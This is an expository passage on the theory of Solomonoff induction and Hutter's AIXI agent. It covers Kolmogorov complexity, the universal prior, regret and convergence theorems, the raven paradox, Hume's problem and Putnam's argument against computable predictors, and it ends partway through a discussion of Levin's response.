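# Can Solomonoff induction's optimality and AIXI's intelligence be formally justified? The case for and against defining intelligence mathematically

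## Predicting with programs, and the agent AIXI

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. The rule covers every pattern that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and drops those that don't match the data. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that predicts in the same way and uses its predictions to choose actions. Both are definitions that no real computer can carry out exactly.

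Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, wrote that the problem of predicting sequences "possesses a universally optimal solution", namely Solomonoff induction. He also argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", meaning one that starts without knowledge of any particular world. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formula for measuring intelligence on which AIXI scores highest. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Much of the dispute over these claims depends on small details of how Solomonoff induction and AIXI work.

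### Programs and their lengths

Solomonoff induction and AIXI both rest on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a fixed, finite list of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The machine follows the rule by writing a symbol or moving one cell left or right, then entering the state the rule specifies. If no rule applies, the machine halts. The symbols on the tape at the start are the input, or program, and the symbols the machine leaves there are the output.

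There are infinitely many Turing machines, one for each list of rules. A string of bits can encode any list of rules, so we can number the machines. A universal Turing machine takes a number $i$ and a string $x$ as input and does whatever machine $i$ would do with $x$. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be a universal machine, and so would an interpreter for Python or Lisp. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure.

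Programs give a way to measure how simple a thing is. Pick one universal machine, $U$, and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a string of a trillion zeros. The string is enormous, but a very short program prints it: loop a trillion times, printing a zero each time. Its complexity is therefore low. For a long irregular string such as 111010110000010…, with no pattern to exploit, there may be nothing better than a program that contains the whole string and prints it.

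Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits, which makes low complexity rare and a sign of a pattern.

The definition depends on the choice of $U$, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two reference machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

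$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

Bédard (2025) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, which goes roughly as follows. Let $q$ be the shortest program for $x$ on $V$. Since $U$ is universal, some fixed code makes $U$ behave like $V$. Putting that code in front of $q$ gives a program for $x$ on $U$ that is longer than $q$ by the length of the code, which doesn't depend on $x$. The same argument works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer translation code.

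The theorem holds only for universal machines that can run another machine's program unchanged after a fixed header, a condition that popular accounts tend to omit. Bédard mentions a universal machine that requires the program to be written as a row of ones, and on such a machine the number of bits added by translation grows with the program. The theorem also sets no limit on the size of $c$. Suppose the longer translation takes 10,000 bits. The difference between the two machines' results hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but for a string of a hundred bits the theorem allows a difference far greater than the length of the string.

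### The universal prior

To predict, one needs hypotheses about where the data come from and a prior, which is the probability assigned to each hypothesis before the data arrive. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) trace Solomonoff's choice of prior to Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the observations, William of Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation, and Thomas Bayes's rule for updating beliefs as evidence comes in.

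A question from an intelligence test shows why the first idea is not enough. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of $k$, and its fifth value is 58. Both rules fit the data, but people choose $2k$ because it is simpler. Solomonoff's prior quantifies that preference. A hypothesis whose shortest program is $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the polynomial needed 40 more bits than $2k$, its starting weight would be about a trillion times smaller, but not zero. A universal prior is any set of starting probabilities that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, usually more to those with shorter programs.

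The factor of one half per bit comes from coin tossing. Feed the reference machine a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of hitting on one particular program of $\ell$ bits is exactly $2^{-\ell}$. Now let $M(x)$ be the chance that the machine's output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk stands for any continuation, and the sum runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$, counting each only up to the last bit needed to produce $x$. Fair coin tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, because fewer bits have to match, so the procedure favours simplicity without an explicit rule to do so.

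There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, so if each counted as a separate program for the same output, with weight $2^{-n}$, every length would add 1 to the total and the sum would be infinite. Solomonoff's first version had this fault, as Bédard explains. Requiring each program to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another, fixes it. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this requirement, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. By Kraft's theorem, the weights of any such set, even an infinite one, add up to at most 1.

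Prediction then needs only Bayes' rule, which eliminates every program whose output disagrees with the data and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. For example, suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs remain. One has 10 bits and repeats 01 forever, and the other has 13 bits and prints 0101 followed by endless ones. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the first program is eliminated and the second takes all the weight. Solomonoff induction applies the same procedure to the full set of programs, so the probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

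Hypotheses may also involve chance, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. No single toss contradicts that hypothesis. Bayes' rule instead multiplies its weight by the probability that it gave to what happened, so a hypothesis that keeps assigning low probability to the actual data fades gradually. The weighted average of the predictions of all such hypotheses is a universal mixture:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

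Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to the data $x$. Rathmanner and Hutter note that $\xi$ and $M$ agree up to a constant factor, even though $M$ uses only deterministic programs. A mixture of deterministic programs can still make probabilistic predictions. For example, someone who knows that a cat is behind one of two doors, and gives the first door a probability of 60%, is mixing two hypotheses that each involve no chance.

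Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to less than one. Mathematicians call a probability-like function with this shortfall a semimeasure.

Solomonoff published the idea in two parts in 1964. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* he described four models of induction, one of which assigns probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. He proved little about them. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 independently proposed what is now called Kolmogorov complexity. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the prior rigorous, first in a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin and then in his 1971 dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic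 Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*. In the dissertation he studied lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approximate with increasing estimates that converge to the true value, though nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are. He proved that one of them, $R$, is universal, meaning that for every other member $Q$ of the class there is a constant $C$ such that $C \cdot R(x) \ge Q(x)$ for all $x$. No computable measure is universal in this sense for the class of computable measures, which is partly why he widened the class.

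Levin also worked out that, under such a prior, the probability of a one after $n$ zeros in a row is typically around $1/n$. He added a caution about the classic example: if the Sun has risen every day for 10,000 years, the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow is about 1 in 3,650,000 only if we know nothing else about the Sun.

The large results about how well this method predicts came later, and they are the grounds for calling it optimal.

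### An agent and its environment

Unlike Solomonoff induction, an agent affects the data it predicts, so it requires a richer model. Legg and Hutter take their model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, and introduce it with what they call the Two Coins Game.

In each round of a simple game, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins. Before they settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and otherwise gets nothing. The player is the agent, and everything else, including the coins and the payment, is the environment. The guess is the agent's action. The environment sends back an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (one dollar or nothing). The model doesn't specify how the agent and the environment work inside, and Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test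 fits into it.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. "Always guess 1" is a policy that ignores the history. It is the best policy if the coins are fair, because one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If the coins land heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so the player should guess 2. A player who does not know whether the coins are biased does better with a policy of counting the results and switching guesses when the coins seem biased. Formally, an environment is also a set of probabilities, which gives the chance of each possible observation and reward for every history.

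Comparing policies requires a single number for success, and that number depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with two agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and keeps doing so. The second explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second draws level at round 640 and leads from then on.

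The usual answer is to discount: multiply a reward $i$ rounds ahead by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away, so an agent with this discount hardly looks further than 20 rounds ahead. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

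$$V^\pi_\mu = \frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability. Dividing by the sum of the discount factors keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. In the game with fair coins, "always guess 1" has value 0.5 and "always guess 0" has value 0.25, whatever the discount. A cruder alternative to discounting is to give the agent a fixed lifetime of $m$ rounds and add up the rewards without shrinking them.

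Decision theorists had long known how to define the policy with the highest value when all the probabilities are given, so an agent that knows its environment only has to calculate that policy. But an agent in a new environment does not know the probabilities.

### The AIXI equation

Hutter's idea was to put a universal mixture where the unknown probabilities should go. He first set it out in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, under the name AIξ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version, for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ rounds, in one line. In round $k$ the agent takes the action

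$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a single program $q$. Each program stands for one way the environment might work, for instance one particular series of coin falls together with a rule for paying out.
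- The sum over $q$ adds up the weights of all programs that respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Part of that sequence has already happened, and the rest is one imagined future. A program that gets even one past toss wrong contributes nothing. This is Bayes' rule at work, although the formula never mentions it: dividing by the total weight of the surviving programs would not change which action comes out on top.
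- $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the reward that the agent would collect in that future, from the present round to the end of its life.
- $\sum_{o_m r_m}$ averages over what the environment might do in the last round, and $\max_{a_m}$ picks the best action for that round. The same pair then applies to the round before, and so on back to the present. Maximising and averaging have to alternate because the agent will have seen the result of each round before it acts in the next.
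- $\arg\max_{a_k}$ selects the action that heads the best of these plans. The agent takes it, receives a real observation and reward, and calculates everything afresh.

The programs in the formula are all deterministic, but the formula also covers random environments as mixtures of deterministic ones, just as $M$ does. AIXI can also explore without a separate instruction to do so. It can choose an action that gives less reward now if what the action reveals would allow better choices later, because the same calculation includes those later choices.

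In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu compare the agent to an ideal scientist. AIXI starts by considering every possible environment, rules out those that conflict with its experience, and acts to get the most reward given those that remain. In the Two Coins Game, it would start without knowing the rules. After some rounds in which it won only when its guess matched the coins, it would have ruled out every program that gave different rewards in those rounds.

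Once someone has fixed the possible actions and perceptions, the lifetime $m$ and the reference machine $U$, the equation determines what AIXI does in every situation, given a rule for breaking ties. Hutter counts this as a merit, since most frameworks for rational agents leave the user to choose the starting beliefs.

Hutter developed the theory at length in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. His 2007 paper with Legg starts from a measure of intelligence, Υ, rather than from an agent. Υ adds up an agent's value over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and AIXI is by construction the agent that maximises it. The 2024 textbook, meant for undergraduates, covers the two decades of work since the first book.

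### Why nobody can run them

Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI are all uncomputable for the same reason. To find the shortest program for a string, one would have to run the shorter candidates and see whether any prints it. Some of those candidates run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. If such a method existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

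One can only approximate $M(x)$, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever one of them prints a string beginning with $x$. The total rises towards $M(x)$ and never exceeds it, but one can never be sure that a short program, still running, will not add a large amount. Vitányi gives this caveat in *A General System for Machine Learning* while praising Solomonoff, whose single distribution can replace any computable prior "with almost the same resulting predictions".

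AIXI inherits the problem because its equation contains the same kind of sum over programs. It also adds a search over possible futures. Even in the Two Coins Game there are three actions and formally six combinations of observation and reward, so each further round of planning multiplies the number of cases by 18. Ten rounds produce about 3.6 trillion cases. A big enough computer could complete this search because it is finite, but the sum over programs rules out an exact calculation. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, without any signal that it has settled. He had called this the model's major drawback in 2000, and by 2012 he described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

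## What the theorems about Solomonoff induction prove

A rule that nobody can run may still serve as an ideal if we can prove that it predicts well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two meanings of "the best possible predictor". A predictor is universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the true ones whenever a computable process generates the data. A process is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities, so a coin that lands heads 70% of the time counts. A predictor is universally optimal if it does almost as well as every rival in some large class, whatever the data. Reliability depends on what the world is like, while optimality only compares a predictor with its rivals. An optimal predictor may therefore do badly on data that all its rivals also predict badly.

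### The most a mixture can lose

None of the terms in a mixture's sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$. Mathematicians call this property dominance. If a hypothesis has weight 1/8, the mixture gives any data at least an eighth of the probability that the hypothesis gives them.

To get from there to a result about prediction, one needs a way of keeping score. The usual choice is logarithmic loss: after each symbol, the predictor pays $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that symbol. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/1024 costs ten. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole string, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss on $x$ is simply $-\log_2$ of the probability the predictor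 gave to $x$. Each hypothesis is also a predictor in its own right, and the mixture's extra loss compared with hypothesis $i$ is

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \nu_i(x) = \log_2\frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \le -\log_2 w_i.$$

This extra loss is the mixture's regret, and the bound on it doesn't depend on the string's length or source. The string can come from a computer program, a coin, or an adversary who knows every prediction in advance and picks the symbols to increase the mixture's loss. With Solomonoff's weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, a rival whose shortest program has 100 bits can beat the universal mixture by at most 100 bits in total.

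### A mixture of three hypotheses

Suppose the mixture contains only "always 1" with weight 1/2, "alternate 1 and 0, starting with 1" with weight 1/4, and a fair coin with weight 1/4. The data are 1010. Each entry in the table is a hypothesis's weight times the probability it assigns to the data so far.

| Data so far | Always 1 | Alternate | Fair coin | Mixture | Loss on latest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
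| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 1.49 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.15 |
| 1010 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.266 | 0.08 |

The mixture has given the data a probability of 0.266, a total loss of about 1.91 bits. "Alternate" has lost nothing, so the mixture can lose at most $-\log_2(1/4)$, or 2 bits. Most of the loss came from the second bit, which eliminated the hypothesis with the most weight. The mixture now gives the next 1 a probability of about 0.97, and if the alternation goes on forever, its total loss will approach 2 bits without exceeding it.

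If the fifth bit is a 0 instead, only the coin is still consistent with the data. The mixture's loss rises to 7 bits, compared with 5 for the coin, and this 2-bit difference is the maximum permitted.

Now suppose the data is 1110 repeated forever. "Alternate" fails at the second bit and "always 1" at the fourth, so from then on the mixture gives every bit a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit per symbol, even though the pattern is simple. The regret bound still holds, because none of the three hypotheses does any better in the long run. The mixture can converge to the truth only if the truth is one of its hypotheses.

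### When the truth is on the list

The simplest case is a sequence that one of the hypotheses predicts with certainty. That hypothesis has no loss, so the mixture's total loss over the infinite sequence is at most $-\log_2 w_i$. Because this total is finite, the losses must shrink towards zero, so the probability given to the correct next symbol tends to 1. The bound also limits the number of mistakes. If the predictor always guesses the more probable bit, each wrong guess means that it gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the loss. If the correct hypothesis has weight $2^{-100}$, the predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes in total. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* likewise concludes that the number of errors is finite in every deterministic environment.

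When chance is involved, no predictor can avoid surprises, and the aim is to match the true probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the hypothesis that really generates the data. With probability one, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol converge to those of $\mu$. Sterkenburg gets this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires that the mixture give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $\mu$. Dominance guarantees that it does. Solomonoff added a rate in 1978, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls his theorem the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, states it for any finite set of symbols:

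$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(\xi(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols $a$, and $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$. The proof again uses dominance, because the squared differences add up to no more than the expected regret, measured in natural logarithms, which dominance bounds. If the true hypothesis has weight $2^{-100}$, the right-hand side is about 69, so on average the mixture's probability for a given symbol is off by more than 0.1 at most about 7,000 times in an infinite sequence.

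The theorem doesn't specify when those lapses happen. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that after a long run of ones, the universal mixture assigns a higher probability to a zero when the number of ones so far has a short description. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that breaks the pattern at a round number is shorter. It is tiny in both cases, but it doesn't fall steadily. Convergence "with probability one" also allows for exceptions. Researchers had believed that convergence holds on every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness for $\mu$, until Hutter found a gap in the published proof. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, reports that the gap can't be closed, because convergence on such sequences can fail.

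Good probabilities should lead to good decisions, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, bounds how good. Score each decision with a loss between 0 and 1, and let the predictor always choose what minimises expected loss according to the mixture. If $L_\xi$ is its total expected loss and $L_\mu$ that of someone who knows the true probabilities, then

$$\left(\sqrt{L_\xi} - \sqrt{L_\mu}\right)^2 \le 2\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

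Counting errors is the special case where a wrong guess has loss 1 and a right guess has loss 0. Suppose the coin that lands heads 70% of the time has weight $2^{-100}$. Someone who knows the coin always guesses heads and makes about 300,000 errors in a million tosses, while the bound allows the mixture at most about 313,000. In a hundred million tosses, the knowledgeable guesser makes about 30 million errors and the mixture is allowed about 30.13 million, so the allowed difference in error rate falls from 1.3 percentage points to 0.13. In general, the allowed excess grows like the square root of the number of unavoidable errors.

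The bound also holds when some errors are worse than others. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, where missing the disease carries a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.01. Predicting cancer has an expected loss of 0.009, while predicting health has an expected loss of 0.1, so cancer is the better prediction even though it is less likely.

Hutter also shows that for some sets of hypotheses and weights, no predictor can improve on the error bound. He further shows that the mixture is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. But mixtures with other positive weights are also Pareto optimal, so this alone gives no reason to prefer Solomonoff's weights.

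All of these results on convergence and errors assume that $\mu$ has a positive weight, which for the universal mixture means that $\mu$ is computable. Optimality can still help where these reliability results don't directly apply, as with a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can calculate. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a simple computable rule, based on the share of heads so far, learns such a coin, and the universal mixture can do only a constant amount worse than that rule.

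### Confirming that all ravens are black

Hutter and Rathmanner argue that Solomonoff induction predicts well and also resolves old puzzles about how evidence supports general statements.

One of these is the zero-prior problem. Let $\theta$ be the proportion of ravens that are black. Pierre-Simon Laplace's classical treatment spreads the initial probability evenly over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. After 1,000 ravens, all black, it gives a reasonable 99% probability that the next ten will be black, but only 0.1% that the next million will be, and zero that every raven in an endless supply will be. The hypothesis "all ravens are black" corresponds to the single point $\theta = 1$, which has zero probability under an even spread. Bayes' rule multiplies that initial probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so it stays at zero however many black ravens are seen.

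The philosopher Patrick Maher suggested assuming that the number of ravens is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that if there are a million ravens and the first thousand are all black, one should, on Maher's account, still be 99.9% sure that a non-black raven exists. An older remedy is to reserve half of the initial probability for $\theta = 1$. After 100 black ravens, the probability that all are black is then 99%. But this remedy doesn't explain why that value should get reserved probability when "exactly half of them are black" gets none. The universal prior gives some probability to every computable value of $\theta$, including 0, 1/2, 1 and $1/\pi$. It can't do so for every real number, since there are too many for each to have positive probability within a finite total.

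With a universal mixture, the probability of "all ravens are black" tends to 1 if a computable process generates the observations and never produces a counterexample. The process needn't draw ravens independently or keep the same proportions over time. This improves on Laplace's treatment. Confirmation still depends on the positive starting weight, which someone had to assign, and the theorem guarantees that this weight is enough.

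Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that confirmation is also extremely slow. For any number $n$, there is a program that produces black ravens up to observation $n$ and then a white one. If $n$ is enormous but easy to describe, such as 10 to the power of a billion, the program is short, and no evidence before observation $n$ can rule it out. So the remaining doubt that all ravens are black shrinks more slowly than $1/f(t)$ for any computable function $f$ that grows without limit. Predictions of the next raven still improve quickly, because a possible white raven in the distant future doesn't affect them.

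### Black ravens and green apples

The raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in the 1940s, starts from two principles that seem reasonable. The first, Nicod's criterion, is that seeing an F that is a G supports the claim that all Fs are Gs. The second is that whatever supports a claim also supports any logically equivalent claim. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so it supports the claim about things that aren't black and therefore also the claim that all ravens are black, even though an apple seems to have nothing to do with the color of ravens.

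Many Bayesians accept this conclusion and add that the support is tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defended it with the example of a bucket of blocks, each red or blue and each square or triangular. Each blue triangle gives some support to the hypothesis that all the square blocks are red, because it leaves one fewer block that might have been a blue square. If only 1% of the blocks are square, a red square should count for much more than a blue triangle. They hoped that Solomonoff induction would give each observation the right weight, but conceded that nobody had proved it.

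Leike and Hutter instead rejected Nicod's criterion. They describe a universal mixture whose weight falls almost entirely on three hypotheses: about 1/2 on an endless series of things that are neither black nor ravens, 1/4 on endless black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 on one black raven followed by endless non-black ones. The probability that all ravens are black starts at about 75%. Observing one black raven eliminates the first hypothesis and lowers that probability to about 50%.

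The effect doesn't depend on that example's hand-picked weights. On any reference machine, if the data follow a computable sequence without non-black ravens, the belief that all ravens are black still drops infinitely often. The cause is the shortfall that makes $M$ a semimeasure. Programs that print the data so far and then print nothing more count in favour of the claim, since they never print a non-black raven, but the next observation eliminates them. If the predictions are rescaled so that they always add up to one, the belief falls only finitely often.

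Leike and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff induction avoids the raven paradox, but their theorem about the rescaled version shows that this conclusion is too generous. Past a certain point in a computable sequence, every observation, including any green apple, raises the belief that all ravens are black. For data drawn at random, they find that whether an observation raises or lowers this belief can depend on the reference machine and on luck.

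A better argument against Nicod's criterion comes from the statistician I. J. Good and does not depend on Solomonoff induction. Suppose one possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black raven is evidence that a white one exists. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) argues that suitable background knowledge can refute any rule of induction, not only Nicod's.

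### Hume's problem

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify learning from experience without circular reasoning. Such learning assumes that the future will resemble the past, and the only reason to believe this is that it has done so before. Leike and Hutter answer that Solomonoff induction rests on mathematics and so "can be justified purely deductively".

Rathmanner and Hutter add that the theory doesn't require the future to resemble the past. A world whose rules change on a given date is another computable hypothesis, with a somewhat longer program. They cite a bound on future errors that depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the true process given the data so far. If the data are a complicated million-bit picture repeated forever, the bound is about a million before the first copy and very small after it. If the future will be quite different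 from the data so far, the bound stays high.

This is more careful than simply assuming that nature is uniform, but it doesn't escape the circularity Hume identified. A forecaster would have to know the true process to know whether the bound is high or low today. The mixture gives a high probability to the Sun rising on Wednesday because the prior gave little weight to programs that stop it on Tuesday, and that weighting came before any data. Deduction can show that the predictions converge if the process is computable, but it can't show that the process is computable. In 2009, Hutter thought that the arguments were probably not yet enough to convince the scientific world, and that closer study might even "discover some catch".

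### Whether the world is computable

The usual defence of the "if" is that known physics gives no reason to doubt it. Hutter wrote that all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision, as long as one allows for probabilities. That allowance covers quantum mechanics, where single events are random but a program can calculate their chances. Bédard presents the physicist David Deutsch's principle that one can build a universal computer able to simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. One can imagine exceptions, such as a machine that does each step in half the time of the one before and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Bédard dismisses this machine on the ground that it can't be physically built.

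The assumption that nature is computable is mild for anyone who already trusts science, and far weaker than the assumptions of ordinary statistics. It is circular as an answer to Hume, since physicists arrived at their theories by induction. Sterkenburg finds the assumption hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

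The assumption that the world is computable may matter less in practice than it seems. Some program can print any finite string, so no finite set of data could show that the assumption is false. A forecaster needs the true process to have a description much shorter than the data. If the description takes a billion bits and there are only a million observations, a bound of a billion errors is no help.

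### Reichenbach's alternative

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument that nobody can show induction will succeed, but he thought one might still show that it succeeds if any method does. His example was the rule of estimating a long-run frequency by the frequency so far. If the frequency settles on a value, the estimates will approach it, and if it never settles, there is no value for any method to find. But many other rules also approach the right value. For example, one could add a million divided by the number of observations to every estimate, capping the result at one. The estimates would still approach the right value eventually, but they would be useless for the first million observations.

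Sterkenburg sees the regret bound as a more promising argument of the same kind. It needs no assumption about nature, it covers every pattern that the rival predictors can exploit, and it limits the mixture's extra loss at every moment, whereas Reichenbach's guarantee applies only in the limit. But it has a version of the same weakness. The theorem holds for any positive weights, even if every sensible hypothesis gets a weight below $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, in which case the bound for those hypotheses is more than a million bits. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge whenever some rival's do. A rival's losses can shrink to zero so slowly that their sum is infinite, and the mixture may then predict badly now and then without exceeding the bound.

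For the argument to cover every method people could use, the rivals must include all computable predictors. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam implies that a mixture of all these predictors is not itself computable, so nobody could use the method that comes out best in the comparison.

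## Why the theorems may not justify induction: computability, the choice of machine and Occam's razor

Putnam published his argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted rules for learning from experience as exact as the rules of logic. Putnam said that such rules should eventually detect every pattern that a computer program can produce, and that a computer should be able to follow them. He then proved that no rules can meet both conditions. This objection and the later ones about the reference machine and Occam's razor dispute what the theorems about Solomonoff induction justify, not the theorems themselves.

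### A sequence to defeat any computable predictor

Sterkenburg gives a short version of Putnam's proof. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it, one bit at a time:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far and read off the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1.
2. Choose a bit whose probability is no more than 1/2. There is always one, because the two probabilities add up to 1.
3. Add that bit to the sequence and return to step 1.

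The sequence is computable, because the predictor is computable and the other steps are trivial. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its loss is at least one bit per symbol. A second predictor that follows the same three steps can predict every bit with certainty and has zero loss. The first predictor's regret therefore grows by at least one bit with every symbol.

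Laplace's treatment of the ravens gives an easy example. If $s$ of the first $n$ bits were 1, the probability that the next bit is 1 is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. To defeat this rule, we always choose the less probable bit, or 0 if there is a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. It returns to 2/4, so the third bit is 0, and then falls to 2/5, so the fourth is 1. Continuing this way produces the simple alternating sequence 010101…

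Adding "alternate 0 and 1" to its hypotheses would repair the rule. But the repaired rule is still a computable predictor, so the three steps produce a new sequence that defeats it, and the same happens after every further repair.

Putnam's argument shows that no method people could use would learn every computable pattern. It doesn't show that computable predictors do badly on ordinary data. Each sequence in the argument is built to defeat one predictor, and in general the obvious way to compute the sequence is to run that predictor at every step.

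### Levin's way out

The mixture of all computable predictors is uncomputable because no program can list all of those predictors. Similarly, no program can list all the computable functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. Suppose one could list them as $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$, leaving out every program that runs forever on some input. Then $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be computable. But $g$ differs from $f_1$ at 1, from $f_2$ at 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list is complete.

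The contradiction disappears if the list includes programs that sometimes run forever. We can then make the list simply by going through all program texts in order. The function $g$ is now on the list, say as number $k$. On input $k$, its program would have to return one more than its own output, so it never returns anything.

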